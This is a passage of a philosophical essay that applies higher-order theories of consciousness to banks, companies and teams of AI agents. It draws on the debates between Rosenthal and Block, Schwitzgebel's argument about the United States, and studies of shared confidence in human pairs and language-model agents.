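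A monitor can be wrong about who belongs to the group and still meet the condition. A person can be wrong about her age or weight, or even about which parts of her body are hers, and still be thinking about herself. In somatoparaphrenia, a condition that can follow brain damage, patients deny that a limb belongs to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one report of a pain that felt "as if it were somebody else's". Liang and Lane argued that such cases threaten Rosenthal's theory, because the patient seems to have a conscious pain without ascribing it to herself. Rosenthal answered that the patient is still aware of the sensation as hers and is wrong only about whose limb it is in. Liang and Lane replied that he had not explained why a person could not also be wrong about who has the pain.

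If Lane and Liang are right, self-reference is less secure in people than Szanto assumes, and groups are less unusual. But his extreme case still has no clear human parallel. A confused patient is a single subject having a thought, whereas the "we" in an annual report might come from a collection of businesses that share little besides a name.

### Conclusions drawn from evidence

The fourth condition is the main obstacle for audits. Rosenthal says on the website Closer to Truth that the higher-order thought "must not seem subjectively to rely on an inference or observation". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who infers from a session with a psychiatrist that he has an unconscious desire to kill his boss. A person might also work out from his own behaviour that he is angry. Each has a true thought about his own state, but the characteristic feel of the desire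 or the anger may be missing. Weisberg and Rosenthal make the same point about someone who learns from a trusted friend that he is jealous.

The bank's auditors read loan files, compare the assumptions in them with property prices, interview staff and reach a conclusion. The bank therefore learns what it believes much as the patient learns that he is angry. Szanto thinks this is true of every group. He writes that "groups have only inferential or observational knowledge of their own states", which they get from supervisory panels, control committees or compliance experts, or by looking back on themselves later. He allows that some members have better access than others, such as an advisory board compared with factory workers, but regards this as a difference of degree. In his view, nobody in the group has the kind of access to its states that a person has to her own.

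A defender of group awareness can reply that the theory excludes only conscious inference, so a higher-order thought may come from any amount of processing the subject isn't aware of. If the subject is the bank, the auditors' reasoning is a problem only if the bank itself is aware of it. Suppose the board receives a single sentence stating what the bank has been assuming, and nobody on the board considers how the auditors arrived at it. By the theory's standard, the auditors' inference would be conscious for the bank only if the bank had a further thought about it. The bank has no such thought, so the sentence meets the theory's condition on inference.

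The reply follows the wording of the condition but makes it very easy to meet. A thermostat would meet it, because nothing seems any way to a thermostat, and so nothing seems to it to rest on inference. Weisberg and Rosenthal require more, namely awareness that seems direct and unmediated. Whether higher-order thoughts can explain such seemings is disputed. The philosopher Jesse Mulder objected in 2016 that they cannot, and Berger replies in *How Things Seem to Higher-Order Thought Theorists* that they can.

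For groups, the condition must be defined functionally, so that an investigator can check it. One option is to ask the group how it knows that it holds a position. The awareness is mediated if the bank's spokesman cites a review from March. It is immediate in the relevant sense if he can say only that this is the bank's view, and nobody would think to look for further support.

A higher-order thought has to seem immediate, and most audits would fail this test. Auditors keep the evidence for their conclusions, and a good audit committee asks to see it. A bank could make its findings seem more immediate by removing the evidence, but this would make its audits less trustworthy.

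Everyday talk inside a company may come closer to meeting the conditions. If a colleague asks the head of lending whether the bank expects property prices to hold, she may say, "Yes, we do." She asserts that the group is in a state, uses "we" and doesn't infer the answer from anything. But she can do this only for positions that the bank has openly adopted. Nobody decided that the bank expects a small loss overall, so it took an audit to discover that expectation. Similarly, people can report their declared opinions at once but may need a therapist's help to discover the rest.

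Whether the ledger entry rests on inference depends on how the lead agent came to write it. If the agent reread the drafts and noticed that all of them assumed the drug worked, it inferred the team's position from the team's behaviour. If it wrote the entry while deciding what to do next, the entry may not rest on any such inference. The words "on the strength of two short trials" do not show which happened, because they give the team's reason for relying on the drug, not the agent's reason for thinking that the team relies on it. Developers can look for signs of inference in the agent's written reasoning, though that text may omit some of what influenced the entry.

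Awareness that begins as an inference can also become more direct. After months of therapy, a patient may begin to notice his anger as it rises. Similarly, planners at the bank might read the audit and, a year later, open meetings by saying "we tend to assume prices will hold" without thinking of the audit. Weisberg and Rosenthal say only that being told about one's jealousy *may* fail to make it conscious. Their condition applies to how the awareness seems when it occurs, so awareness that began with a report could later meet it.

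### Rocks, livers and exposure figures

The theory itself also has a difficulty, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman raised in 1993 as the "problem of the rock." Thinking about a rock does not make the rock conscious, so it is unclear why thinking about a belief should make the belief conscious. If awareness alone is enough, rocks should become conscious when people think about them. If something else is needed, that extra factor may provide most of the explanation, and the appeal to awareness explains little.

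Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that a higher-order thought represents the thinker as being in a state, and there is no such thing as being in a rock state. This answer doesn't cover liver states, which people do have. Someone who has studied biology can think "I am metabolising bilirubin" (a pigment the liver processes) and may well be right, but her liver state still isn't conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that liver states cannot set off spontaneous thoughts about themselves, because people are not built that way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a simpler response, that the theory is only about mental states.

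For a company, the tyres in a warehouse are like rocks, and a bank's exposure is like a liver state, since it belongs to the bank but isn't mental. The answer about spontaneous thoughts then gives an awkward result, because a limit-monitoring system can send an alert seconds after a trade, without anyone reasoning about it, while the bank's assumption about property can go unreported for years. If consciousness depends on which states are set up to trigger a report about themselves, the bank's exposure is a better candidate than its beliefs.

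A defender can avoid this only by insisting that the target be mental, but then Rupert's doubt about whether a bank's position is enough like a belief applies again.

The theory can also answer the rock problem by denying that a higher-order thought changes its target. For Weisberg and Rosenthal, consciousness is a matter of how a subject's mental life appears to that subject, not an intrinsic property of the subject's mental states. A house can become the house next door without changing inside, simply because someone moves in beside it. An audit finding could likewise leave the bank's assumption unchanged and alter only how the bank appears to itself. But on this view, a group can appear to itself to have beliefs that it doesn't have.

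### A risk policy that nobody follows

Weisberg and Rosenthal describe three cases in which a person thinks that she is seeing red. In the first she is seeing red, in the second her visual system is representing green, and in the third she is in no visual state at all. On Rosenthal's theory, it is like seeing red for her in all three, because what it is like for her depends only on how she represents herself.

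A company can get into all three situations. A bank's directors might write in its annual report, "We regard commercial property as high-risk and lend against it cautiously," and sincerely believe it. In the first case, the bank does lend cautiously. In the second, its lending officers, pricing models and capital plans all treat property as safe. In the third, every branch does as it likes and no part of the firm follows the policy, so the bank has no view on property and the directors' thought is empty.

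Block thinks such cases refute the theory in its usual form. According to the Brains Blog, he distinguishes modest from ambitious versions. A modest version tries to explain only what makes a state conscious in the sense that its subject is aware of it, while an ambitious version also tries to explain phenomenal consciousness. Block accepts that a sensation might be phenomenally conscious without its subject being aware of it.

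His objection to the ambitious version, as Weisberg and Rosenthal reconstruct it, starts from the claim that a conscious state is one that the subject is aware of being in. In the empty case there is no such state, so the person has no conscious state. But the theory also implies that the empty case is just like seeing red, and an experience that nobody could tell apart from a conscious one must be conscious. The theory therefore implies both that the person has a conscious state and that she does not.

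Block called the higher-order approach "defunct" in the journal *Analysis* in 2011, and Rosenthal and Weisberg each replied in the same issue. Weisberg (2011) accepts Block's charge that he is abusing the notion of what an experience is like, but argues that his use captures the sense that matters for a theory of consciousness. In their later joint entry, Rosenthal and Weisberg mainly reply that the state a higher-order thought is about need not exist. Macbeth is in a sense aware of a dagger, although there isn't one. In the same sense, a person can be aware of being in a state that she is not in, and they hold that this is enough for a conscious state. This means that some conscious states don't exist, which many readers will find hard to accept.

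Weisberg and Rosenthal also offer evidence that inner awareness can be wrong. In change blindness, people fail to notice that an object in front of them has changed. They still seem to see its old feature, though tests show that their visual system has registered the new one. This supports the possibility of misrepresentation better than the possibility of empty thoughts, since the visual system represents the object throughout. Weisberg and Rosenthal regard the empty case as an extreme form of the same error. Lau and Brown argue in *The Empirical Case for Conscious Experiences without First-Order Representations* that to say experience follows the first-order content whenever the two levels disagree would in effect give up the higher-order approach.

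The empty case, in which a higher-order thought represents a state that doesn't exist, is less strange in a company than in a person. Few people would be surprised to hear that a company was wrong about its own policy. Weisberg and Rosenthal think the empty case seems impossible in people partly because people have no independent way to check their inner awareness, as they can check sight by touch. But anyone with access can check a bank's annual report against a sample of its loan files.

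Two replies to the problem of empty higher-order thoughts are less convincing for companies than for people. Weisberg and Rosenthal argue that a higher-order thought is never completely empty, because the thinker exists and the thought is at least about her. Szanto's doubt about "we" puts this in question for groups. If the branches have nothing in common except a logo, the directors' sentence might describe a state that doesn't exist in a group that doesn't exist either. The other reply is that the brain may prevent empty thoughts, because a higher-order state might not form without feedback from the state it is about. Companies have no such safeguard, since a board can adopt a risk policy that consultants wrote without anybody speaking to a lending officer.

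If, as Rosenthal's version implies, the bank's awareness of itself as cautious is the same in all three situations, an investigator could learn about that awareness by studying the directors' thought alone. Finding out whether the bank really has a view about property would tell her only whether the awareness was accurate.

### Where the versions of the theory disagree

On other, relational versions of the theory, a higher-order thought produces a conscious state only if it is suitably related to a state that exists. The philosopher Rocco Gennaro defends such a view. He requires the concepts in the thought to match the state at least partly, and he finds it hard to see how an unconscious thought could produce an experience on its own. The match can be loose. Gennaro suggests that when people with brain damage can see a whistle but not recognise it, their higher-order thoughts might apply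 only concepts such as "silver" and "roundish".

On a joint-determination version, the state and the thought both contribute to what the experience is like. The table applies the three versions to the directors' sentence, "We lend against property cautiously."

| Version | The bank lends cautiously | The bank treats property as safe | The bank has no view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The higher-order thought alone decides (Rosenthal and Weisberg) | Aware of itself as cautious | Aware of itself as cautious | Aware of itself as cautious |
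| Relational, with Gennaro's matching requirement | Aware of itself as cautious | No conscious state, because the thought and the state conflict | No conscious state |
| Joint determination | Aware of itself as cautious | An awareness that depends on both the thought and the bank's actual view | Reduced or none, depending on how much the state has to contribute |

If the bank avoids lending on shopping centres but has no rule about offices, the directors' general claim to be cautious is too broad but not simply false. On Gennaro's view, this could be a partial match, and the bank might be aware of itself as cautious. Most policies probably match practice imperfectly, with some parts of the firm following some of the rules. The relational version would then require an investigator to find out how far practice and policy agree, which is much closer to what an auditor does.

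Weisberg and Rosenthal think Gennaro needs to explain the "glue" that guarantees a match between the thought and its target. Without that explanation, they say, his view only restates the standard theory. They object similarly to Uriah Kriegel, who holds that a conscious state is one complex state, part of which represents the rest. On his view, there is no conscious state if either part is missing, so the empty case cannot arise. They ask why the part that represents could not occur by itself.

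The philosopher Richard Brown holds instead that the higher-order state is the one that is phenomenally conscious, even if the subject is unaware of having it. This removes the problem of the missing target, because the conscious state is the thought, which does exist. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that on his view there is nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. On Brown's view, an investigator of the bank would have to examine the directors' thought, whether or not it was true.

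Kriegel's theory concerns individual minds, but it fits something that groups often do. When a board passes the motion "We regard commercial property as high-risk", the vote both settles the bank's view and represents the bank as holding it, rather than reporting a view the bank already had. An orchestrator can do the same with a ledger entry. "We are treating the drug as unproven" may be false when the orchestrator writes it, because every draft so far assumes that the drug works, and become true a few minutes later, once the orchestrator has read the entry and sent a subagent to look for better trials.

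Standard higher-order theory has trouble with such declarations because it needs two distinct states and they supply only one. A single state would be enough on a self-representational theory. Weisberg and Rosenthal ask what would hold the parts of that state together, and here it would be the lending officers and subagents who carry out the declaration. The bank or the team would again need evidence to know whether they had done so.

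## Can a group tell reliable signals from noise in its own perception?

Pettit holds that an incorporated agent, his term for an organised group that acts as a unit, needs no perceptions of its own. Its members perceive the world, and the group forms its beliefs from their reports. A bank, for example, learns that property prices have fallen because its employees read valuations and tell the board. This is a problem for applying perceptual reality monitoring to groups, because a group without perceptions would have no perceptual signals to sort from noise.

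Butlin and colleagues note that the theory treats its four indicators as necessary and jointly sufficient. If Pettit is right, HOT-1 (noisy or generative perception) and HOT-4 (a smooth space of qualities) have nothing to apply to in a group. A group would also lack the basis for HOT-2 (the monitor) and HOT-3 (beliefs that depend on the monitor), because both build on HOT-1. No published work seems to apply the four indicators to companies or AI teams, so matching them to candidates requires inference.

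### Whether a group can perceive

Pettit's description fits many AI collectives. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents different partial observations of the same situation, so they had to talk to reach a joint decision. Even with mathematical tools, the models sometimes failed to pool what they had seen or to reason correctly from it. Such a team knows about the whole situation only through its members' messages.

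But suppose the tyre wholesaler replaces its stock count with cameras. Software counts the tyres on each shelf from the images, enters the counts in the stock records and orders more when they fall too low. No employee looks at the images or the counts, so the company acts on a representation of its warehouse that nobody reported. Members are people or AI agents, and simple counting software is neither, though a defender of Pettit could call it a member and its output a report. The software is more like an eye, which sends signals to the brain without telling it anything. A network of river gauges that opens floodgates when the water rises is similar.

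AI collectives with a shared data feed are harder to classify. *Training-Free Time Series Classification via In-Context Reasoning with LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that each classify one channel of the same recording, such as the data from one of a machine's sensors. An aggregator then combines their labels, but it receives only those labels and the agents' confidence, so Pettit could say that the agents perceive and the aggregator gets reports. The wholesaler's cameras are a clearer counterexample. Strictly, though, Pettit claims only that a group needs no perceptions, so some groups could still have them.

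### HOT-1: several sources of perceptual activity

A system meets HOT-1 if its perceptual activity can come from more than one source. The wholesaler's tyre count for a shelf may come from the tyres themselves, from glare on the lens or from an image that failed to refresh. If a pallet blocks the view, the software may fill the gap with the number it expects from delivery records, much as expectation shapes what a person sees. The best AI candidate is a team whose agents read a shared camera feed through a model that can describe objects that aren't there.

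Both candidates seem to meet the condition, but this is weak evidence that they are conscious. Butlin and colleagues suggest that HOT-1 may be necessary for consciousness without making it much more likely. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, warn that systems can satisfy any theory of consciousness in fairly trivial ways. On a loose reading, any spreadsheet cell would meet HOT-1, since its number could be a measurement, a forecast or a typing error. A stricter reading requires expectations to act on the same representations that carry the signal from outside. The camera software passes this test if it writes seen and guessed tyres into the same field, but a bank that keeps its forecasts and measurements in separate documents does not.

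### HOT-2: a monitor for the signal

Butlin and colleagues sketch how engineers could build the monitor. One network turns sensory data into perceptual representations. A second takes the first network's activity as input and outputs the probability that a representation is accurate. Training the second network requires some evidence of accuracy, which engineers can get by averaging noisy representations over time or comparing one sense with another. They can also train the network to predict what comes next, because signals from outside are sometimes more predictable than random noise.

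The wholesaler could do much the same by putting weight sensors under the shelves. Software would compare the camera's count with the weight, and with the previous hour's count minus recorded sales. If the count fell by 400 tyres within a minute without a sale, the software would give the new count a low probability. This is a better corporate candidate for HOT-2 than an audit of internal control, which rates a procedure over a whole year. The software rates individual signals as they arrive, and does so automatically, as the theory requires. Most companies instead check documents and people's reports, which are not the company's perceptions.

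### Measuring how good a monitor is

Psychologists measure self-monitoring by asking people to make judgements and rate their confidence in each, then comparing the ratings with whether the judgements were correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes two properties of such ratings. Calibration is whether confidence matches accuracy, for example whether answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Sensitivity is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

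Suppose the wholesaler's cameras count 100 shelves and get 80 right. A monitor that gives every count an 80 per cent chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone find the 20 errors. A monitor that gives 60 per cent to every correct count and 50 per cent to every wrong one is poorly calibrated but separates them perfectly. Sensitivity therefore matters more than calibration for sorting signals from noise. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes that poor calibration leads users to misread a confidence score, but a score with zero sensitivity can't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

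Sensitivity also depends on how well the system does the task itself, which signal detection theory measures as d′ ("d-prime"). This is the distance between a system's typical responses to signal and to noise, in units of their spread. A camera system that reports a tyre in 84 per cent of the occupied spaces and 16 per cent of the empty ones has a d′ of about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If the system's meta-d′ is 1, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.5, so its confidence ratings are only half as sensitive as its decisions. The ratio can exceed 1 if more information arrives after the decision, for example from the weight sensors.

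### Two people and a faint target

The same questions arise when two people judge together. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs two brief displays, one after the other. Each display was a ring of six striped patches, and one patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast. Each person decided alone which display contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer, and then learned the correct one.

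The researchers varied the contrast and plotted how often each person, and each pair, chose the second display. A steeper curve meant higher sensitivity (s). They then compared the pairs' results with four models of what the members share. The last two columns give each model's prediction for pairs whose members have sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.6, and of 1.0 and 0.3.

| Model | What the members share | Pair's sensitivity | 1.0 and 0.6 | 1.0 and 0.3 |
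|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Their choices | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Behaviour and feedback | Their choices, while learning who is usually right | The larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weighted confidence sharing | How confident each is on that trial | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| Direct signal sharing | What each saw and how reliable it was | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.17 | 1.04 |

If two members share only their confidence, the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2, where s₁ and s₂ are the members' individual sensitivities. The pair outperforms its better member only when the weaker member has more than √2 − 1, or about 0.41, of the stronger member's sensitivity. For example, a partner with 0.6 of the stronger member's sensitivity improves on that member's performance, while a partner with 0.3 makes it worse.

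The formula follows from treating confidence as the strength of what a person saw divided by that person's own noise. Adding two such numbers adds the sensitivities, but each number carries one unit of noise, and two independent units combine to √2. A weak partner therefore adds as much noise as a strong one but much less signal. A pair that shared the signals themselves, along with their reliability, could give the weak partner less weight and would never do worse than its better member.

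In the first experiment, 15 pairs with similar sensitivities did better than their better members. This ruled out the coin-flip and feedback models but could not distinguish the confidence-sharing model from the direct-sharing model. In the second, the researchers secretly added noise to one or both partners' displays on random trials. The 11 pairs still did better than their better members when both partners had the same amount of noise. When only one had it, they did no better than the better member, as the confidence-sharing model predicts, and significantly worse than the direct-sharing model predicts. In most cases with a sensitivity ratio below 0.4, the pair did worse than its better member. But performance across all the unequal trials was not reliably below the better member's, so the evidence that a bad partner does harm is weaker than the evidence that one fails to help.

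Two further experiments separated the effects of talking and feedback. Pairs who could talk beat their better member even when they never learned the right answers, but pairs who could exchange only their choices did not, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. Bahrami and colleagues conclude that people can communicate their confidence well enough to use it almost optimally, though they can't rule out that the pairs shared more detailed information and used it badly.

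### Does the pair monitor itself?

In the confidence-sharing model, two people each assess their own perception and a rule combines the results, but nothing assesses how reliable their joint view is. The psychologist Koriat replicated the advantage of two heads without any interaction, by taking the answer of the more confident person (abstract reproduced on Bownds's blog, 2012). A researcher could apply that rule to two people who have never met, and it would be odd to say that they monitor themselves as a pair.

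Partners who talk to each other are less separate than this suggests. *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* (Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami, 2016) gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella, which may depend on the sky or on whether other people are carrying one. It examines how much each kind of evidence contributes to confidence in pairs who decided first alone and then together by sharing bets on their answers. A person who becomes more confident because her partner agrees is relying partly on his perception, though the confidence is still her own.

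To test whether the pair itself monitors its answers, an experimenter could ask for one joint bet on each joint answer and calculate the pair's meta-d′. If the joint bets separated right from wrong answers better than any combination of the two private ratings, the discussion would have produced an assessment that neither member had alone. Bahrami and colleagues measured the accuracy of the joint decisions, which doesn't settle whether this happens.

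*Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (Shea, Boldt and colleagues, 2014) defines metacognition as control that uses a representation of some property of a cognitive process. For example, when neurons give conflicting signals about the length of a line, the amount of conflict carries information about how reliable the perception is. If the brain uses this information to set how much weight the perception gets, that counts as metacognition. The paper calls this kind "system 1 metacognition". It is automatic, works within one individual, and occurs in many animals.

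System 1 learning in one person's head has no access to signals in another's. On their hypothesis, the slower and explicit "system 2 metacognition" exists to overcome this limit, because it lets people control a joint task by telling each other how reliable their own processes are. It does three kinds of work:

- It puts information about a cognitive process into a form that a person can report.
- It works out what to do about the information, for example to start again or to give one person's opinion less weight.
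- It infers reliability from indirect cues, such as a slow response, when direct information is missing.

Groups can also discuss what such cues mean and teach their conclusions to new members. The wholesaler might require staff to recount a shelf if the person who counted it felt unsure, in which case a company rule would be responding to an individual employee's doubt. Shea and colleagues say that the representations concern, in the first instance, one's own cognitive processes, so their account supports control by the pair more clearly than self-monitoring by the pair. A committee that learned to distrust its joint estimates whenever the chair spoke first would be closer to self-monitoring, because it would represent how it reaches its judgements.

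Conversation is also not automatic, unlike the mechanism in perceptual reality monitoring. People discussing their doubts use System 2 metacognition, which has limited capacity. *Knowing Ourselves Together*, which builds on Shea and colleagues' account, describes it as slow, deliberate and dependent on conscious representations. If a company's monitor consisted of employees discussing their doubts, it would depend on the employees' own consciousness, so it would be poor evidence that the company itself was conscious.

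### Language models that share their confidence

Agents in an AI collective can pass on a confidence score automatically. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) addresses the problem that an agent cannot tell whether a report it receives from another agent is reliable. Its training method, MASCAL, rewards agents both for completing the task and for stating probabilities that match how often they are right. The resulting teams were more accurate than single agents, teams that passed on no confidence scores, and earlier confidence-based methods. Models trained in a two-step chain also worked in longer chains.

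This is the best AI candidate for HOT-2 in these studies, since each report includes a reliability score that the receiving agent uses. But the reports are answers pieced together from web pages, not perceptions, and each agent scores only its own answer.

It is also uncertain whether a model's confidence is about itself. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that a model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicts another model's performance roughly as well as its own. Such confidence mostly represents the question, which makes it a first-order state. In Bahrami's first experiment, by contrast, both partners saw the same display, and their confidence helped them choose between their answers. If it had reflected only how hard the display was, it would have been equally high or low for both and would not have helped, so it must have carried information about what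 each had seen. Training like MASCAL's might give models more individual self-assessment, but better accuracy alone wouldn't show that it had.

Mixing models doesn't seem to help much either. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) asked models for estimates with uncertainty ranges and checked whether wider ranges went with larger errors. The correlation was 0.568 for GPT-5, 0.283 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.466 for a mixed group, so the group was no better at assessing itself than its best member. Part of each correlation may arise because hard tasks produce both wide ranges and large errors.

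*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) comes closer to giving the group a confidence of its own. For 30 pairs of models on five benchmarks, it combined the two debating agents' answers and confidence into one answer with one probability. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the combined probabilities had a better Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. But the developers fitted the weights for combining the signals beforehand on separate data, so part of the assessment came from outside the pair. The calculation also assumes that the two agents' signals are independent, but debate makes them dependent. If one agent persuades the other, the method may count the same evidence twice.

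Other studies give reasons for caution. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), weighting 16 answers from one small model by its stated confidence beat a simple majority vote, but the paper does not present this as evidence that the confidence was calibrated. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites work by Prasad and Nguyen in which debating models started out overconfident and became more confident, reaching levels that could not all be justified. For example, two opponents cannot both have an 80 per cent chance of winning, but each claim could look reasonable on its own, so only a monitor that compared them would detect the problem.

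### HOT-3: beliefs that follow the monitor

HOT-3 has two parts, a general system of beliefs and a strong disposition to follow the monitor, and companies and AI teams tend to have them in different places.

Butlin and colleagues describe a design in which a perception influences later reasoning more when it is tagged more strongly as real, and the reasoning system cannot change the tags. This would explain why an illusion still looks real to someone who knows it is one. In a company, managers can often change the tags. When JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its risk limit in 2012, the bank raised its own limit and the office adopted a model that halved the reported risk. The bank's view of its risk affected its decisions about limits and its statements to investors, so it had a general system of beliefs, but it was only weakly disposed to accept what its monitors reported.

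The wholesaler's ordering software, by contrast, will always ignore a count that the monitor marks as unreliable, if the developers build it that way. It may also keep ordering tyres because of a wrong count that the monitor has passed, even when everyone at the company knows the count is wrong. This resembles the way an illusion persists after we know it is false, but the software can't use the count to reconsider a bank loan or a delivery promise. The best corporate candidate would be a company whose purchasing, lending and sales plans all drew on the same monitored figures and whose managers couldn't adjust the monitor to suit themselves.

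The time-series aggregator also follows its inputs mechanically. When the agents disagree, it weights their votes by their confidence, and if no agent gives a valid label, it returns no decision and zero confidence. But it only produces a label and doesn't reason about what to do next. An orchestrator can reason about the whole task, and Butlin and colleagues suggest that reasoning about how to reach a goal may be enough for belief in this context. Yet an orchestrator receives "30 per cent confident" as text and may ignore it, as agents in failed runs often ignore one another's input. Developers could combine the two designs by reducing the influence of doubtful reports before the orchestrator receives them. They would then have to test whether doubt about one report changed every part of the plan that relied on it.

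### HOT-4: a space of qualities

According to the theory behind HOT-4, two experiences feel more alike the harder it is for the system to tell them apart. Companies usually tell things apart by category. The wholesaler's ordering system treats two tyres with the same stock code as identical, and code 17 as no closer to code 18 than to code 90. A dashboard that turns from green to amber divides a continuous quantity into absolute categories, which is the kind of coding HOT-4 excludes. The dollar value of a bank's risk is continuous, but a single scale of money is a poor candidate for a space of perceptual qualities.

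The wholesaler's cameras again do better, because the neural network that processes their images can have the smooth and sparse coding that HOT-4 requires. Some studies have found that such networks group images in ways that resemble activity in the human visual system, although later ones complicate the comparison. But the network sends only tyre counts to the rest of the company, so the company as a whole can't tell a worn tyre from a slightly more worn one unless somebody adds a category for it.

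AI collectives lose the same information when agents describe images to each other in words. An agent that reads "dark red" in a message cannot tell how close the colour was to brown. The best candidate for a group with a smooth space of its own would be a team whose agents share the network's internal representations directly, so that several of them could compare two shades without naming either. Even then, the smooth space would at first be the network's. It could be attributed to the team only if the team used those fine differences in its own decisions, for example by sending a robot to inspect a tyre that looked slightly more worn than the one beside it.

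## Is the awareness the group's or that of the people who do the monitoring?

The internal auditors who write "We have been lending on the assumption that our property loss will be small" are conscious, and so are the directors who read the finding. The bank can meet the conditions for higher-order thought only if a thought in one of these people's heads can count as the bank's. The obvious alternative is that the auditors and directors know something about the bank while the bank itself is aware of nothing.

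### Schwitzgebel's argument about the United States

The boldest case for the group is Schwitzgebel (2014). *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* argues that, given materialism, the United States probably has a stream of experience over and above the experiences of its members. Materialism here is the view that people have experiences because the matter they are made of is organised in the right way. Schwitzgebel uses "the United States" to mean a concrete thing, scattered in space, whose parts include people.

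Schwitzgebel starts with rabbits, which most materialists regard as conscious. He thinks materialists should also accept consciousness in aliens who behave much as people do but have very different bodies, and he imagines two such species. The supersquids of Sirius have brains spread through a thousand tentacles, which they can detach and send across the sea while light signals keep their thinking unified. The antheads of Antares look like woolly mammoths and talk like people, but their heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Antheads appreciate Shakespeare, though none of their insects know anything about him. If both species could be conscious, a conscious being can have physically separate parts, and those parts can be animals. A materialist who accepts this needs some other reason to deny that a country is conscious, and Schwitzgebel can't find a good one.

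He then argues that the United States has what materialists think is special about brains, beginning with the amount of information it exchanges. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The country has only about 3 × 10⁸ people, but a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells, and most of what Americans see is partly the work of other people. If one part in 300 of this stimulation counts as exchange between people, the total is

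3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴.

Schwitzgebel grants that a large quantity of information is not enough for consciousness, since a huge download would not be conscious. The information has to serve coordinated, goal-directed behaviour, and perhaps self-monitoring too. The United States responds to threats, and its army goes round a mountain rather than crashing into it. His evidence of self-monitoring is that the Pentagon monitors the Army and itself, the Census Bureau counts the population, the State Department announces the country's position on foreign affairs, and Congress might resolve that Americans hate tyranny. The country can also report some of its internal states, such as the approximate unemployment rate, but not others, such as how many foreign spies work in the CIA.

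For a higher-order theory, some of these examples are better evidence than others. A census represents the country's people rather than its mental states, and the Pentagon's monitoring of the Army mostly concerns conduct. The State Department's announcements are better evidence because they ascribe a position to the country, though an announcement may also create the position it describes. A resolution about apple pie ascribes an attitude that the country may not have. Schwitzgebel says that most higher-order theorists explain too little about first-order states for him to judge whether the United States has them. He adds that if it does, it probably has higher-order states too. But a company can have beliefs and many monitors, none of which represents those beliefs, so this inference needs more support than he gives it.

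He isn't sure what his argument achieves. It may be a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to find criteria that exclude it, or a reason to distrust theories meant to cover every possible mind.

### Dependence on the members' minds

Fred Dretske suggested to Schwitzgebel in correspondence that the United States can't be conscious because its representations depend on the conscious states of others. A column of mercury represents temperature only because people use it as a thermometer, and this use does not make the mercury conscious. Schwitzgebel replies that citizens are parts of the country, whereas the thermometer's users are outside it. This reply works better for internal auditors, who are part of the company, than for an outside accounting firm, whose reading of the company's books is closer to someone reading a thermometer.

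David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the complex abilities of the United States may come mostly from individual people's abilities and very little from the relations between them. In an extreme case, two tiny people steer a mammoth from inside while talking to each other. The two pilots may be conscious, but it is hard to believe that the mammoth is too. Schwitzgebel answers that the human mind's abilities also come mostly from its subsystems. A rabbit's visual system may detect a snake largely by itself and then pass the result on. He also points out that 300 million people exchange far more information than two pilots do.

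His answer is weaker for a committee. Suppose one of eight directors works out that the bank has misjudged its exposure and tells the other seven, who agree. The insight came from one person's abilities, and the discussion only spread it, so the committee resembles the two pilots more than it resembles the country.

### Kammerer's principle

An anti-nesting principle rules out conscious beings inside other conscious beings. Hilary Putnam stipulated one for pain in the 1960s so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature that feels pain, and integrated information theory includes an exclusion rule with a similar effect. Ned Block objected to Putnam's version by imagining tiny conscious organisms that enter a person's brain and take over the work of some neurons. Her behaviour stays the same, but Putnam's rule implies that she is no longer conscious.

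Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, offers a narrower rule, the Sophisticated Anti-Nesting Principle. Suppose that a whole, W, has a functional property P that would normally be enough to give W a conscious state S. According to the principle, W still lacks S if at least one part of W plays a role in its organisation that meets both of these conditions:

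- **(A)** Given the nature of the role and the theory of consciousness in use, the part can play the role only if it has conscious mental states that represent W: what W is, does or should do. That is, the part has a functional property Q that is sufficient for it to have such a state, R.
- **(B)** If no part of W played a role of this kind, W would no longer have P, or any other functional property sufficient for S.

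If a group is organised in the way an experience requires, but only because its conscious members represent the group, then the group does not have that experience.

On this principle, the antheads can be conscious because the insects have no thoughts about the mammoth. The person in Block's story can also be conscious, even if the organisms think about her, because a neuron could do an organism's work, so condition (B) fails. The United States meets both conditions. Its citizens think about the country, and Kammerer argues that it could not behave in such complex ways if neurons or simple computers replaced them, or if they did not know they formed a group.

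The principle applies to one conscious state at a time. Kammerer imagines that the organisms in Block's story decide to make their host talk about a theorem too hard for any human. The host keeps her ordinary experiences but has no conscious thoughts about the theorem as long as she depends on the organisms to produce the talk. Similarly, the principle could rule out one kind of awareness in a company and leave open whether it has others.

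### Why the principle applies to auditors

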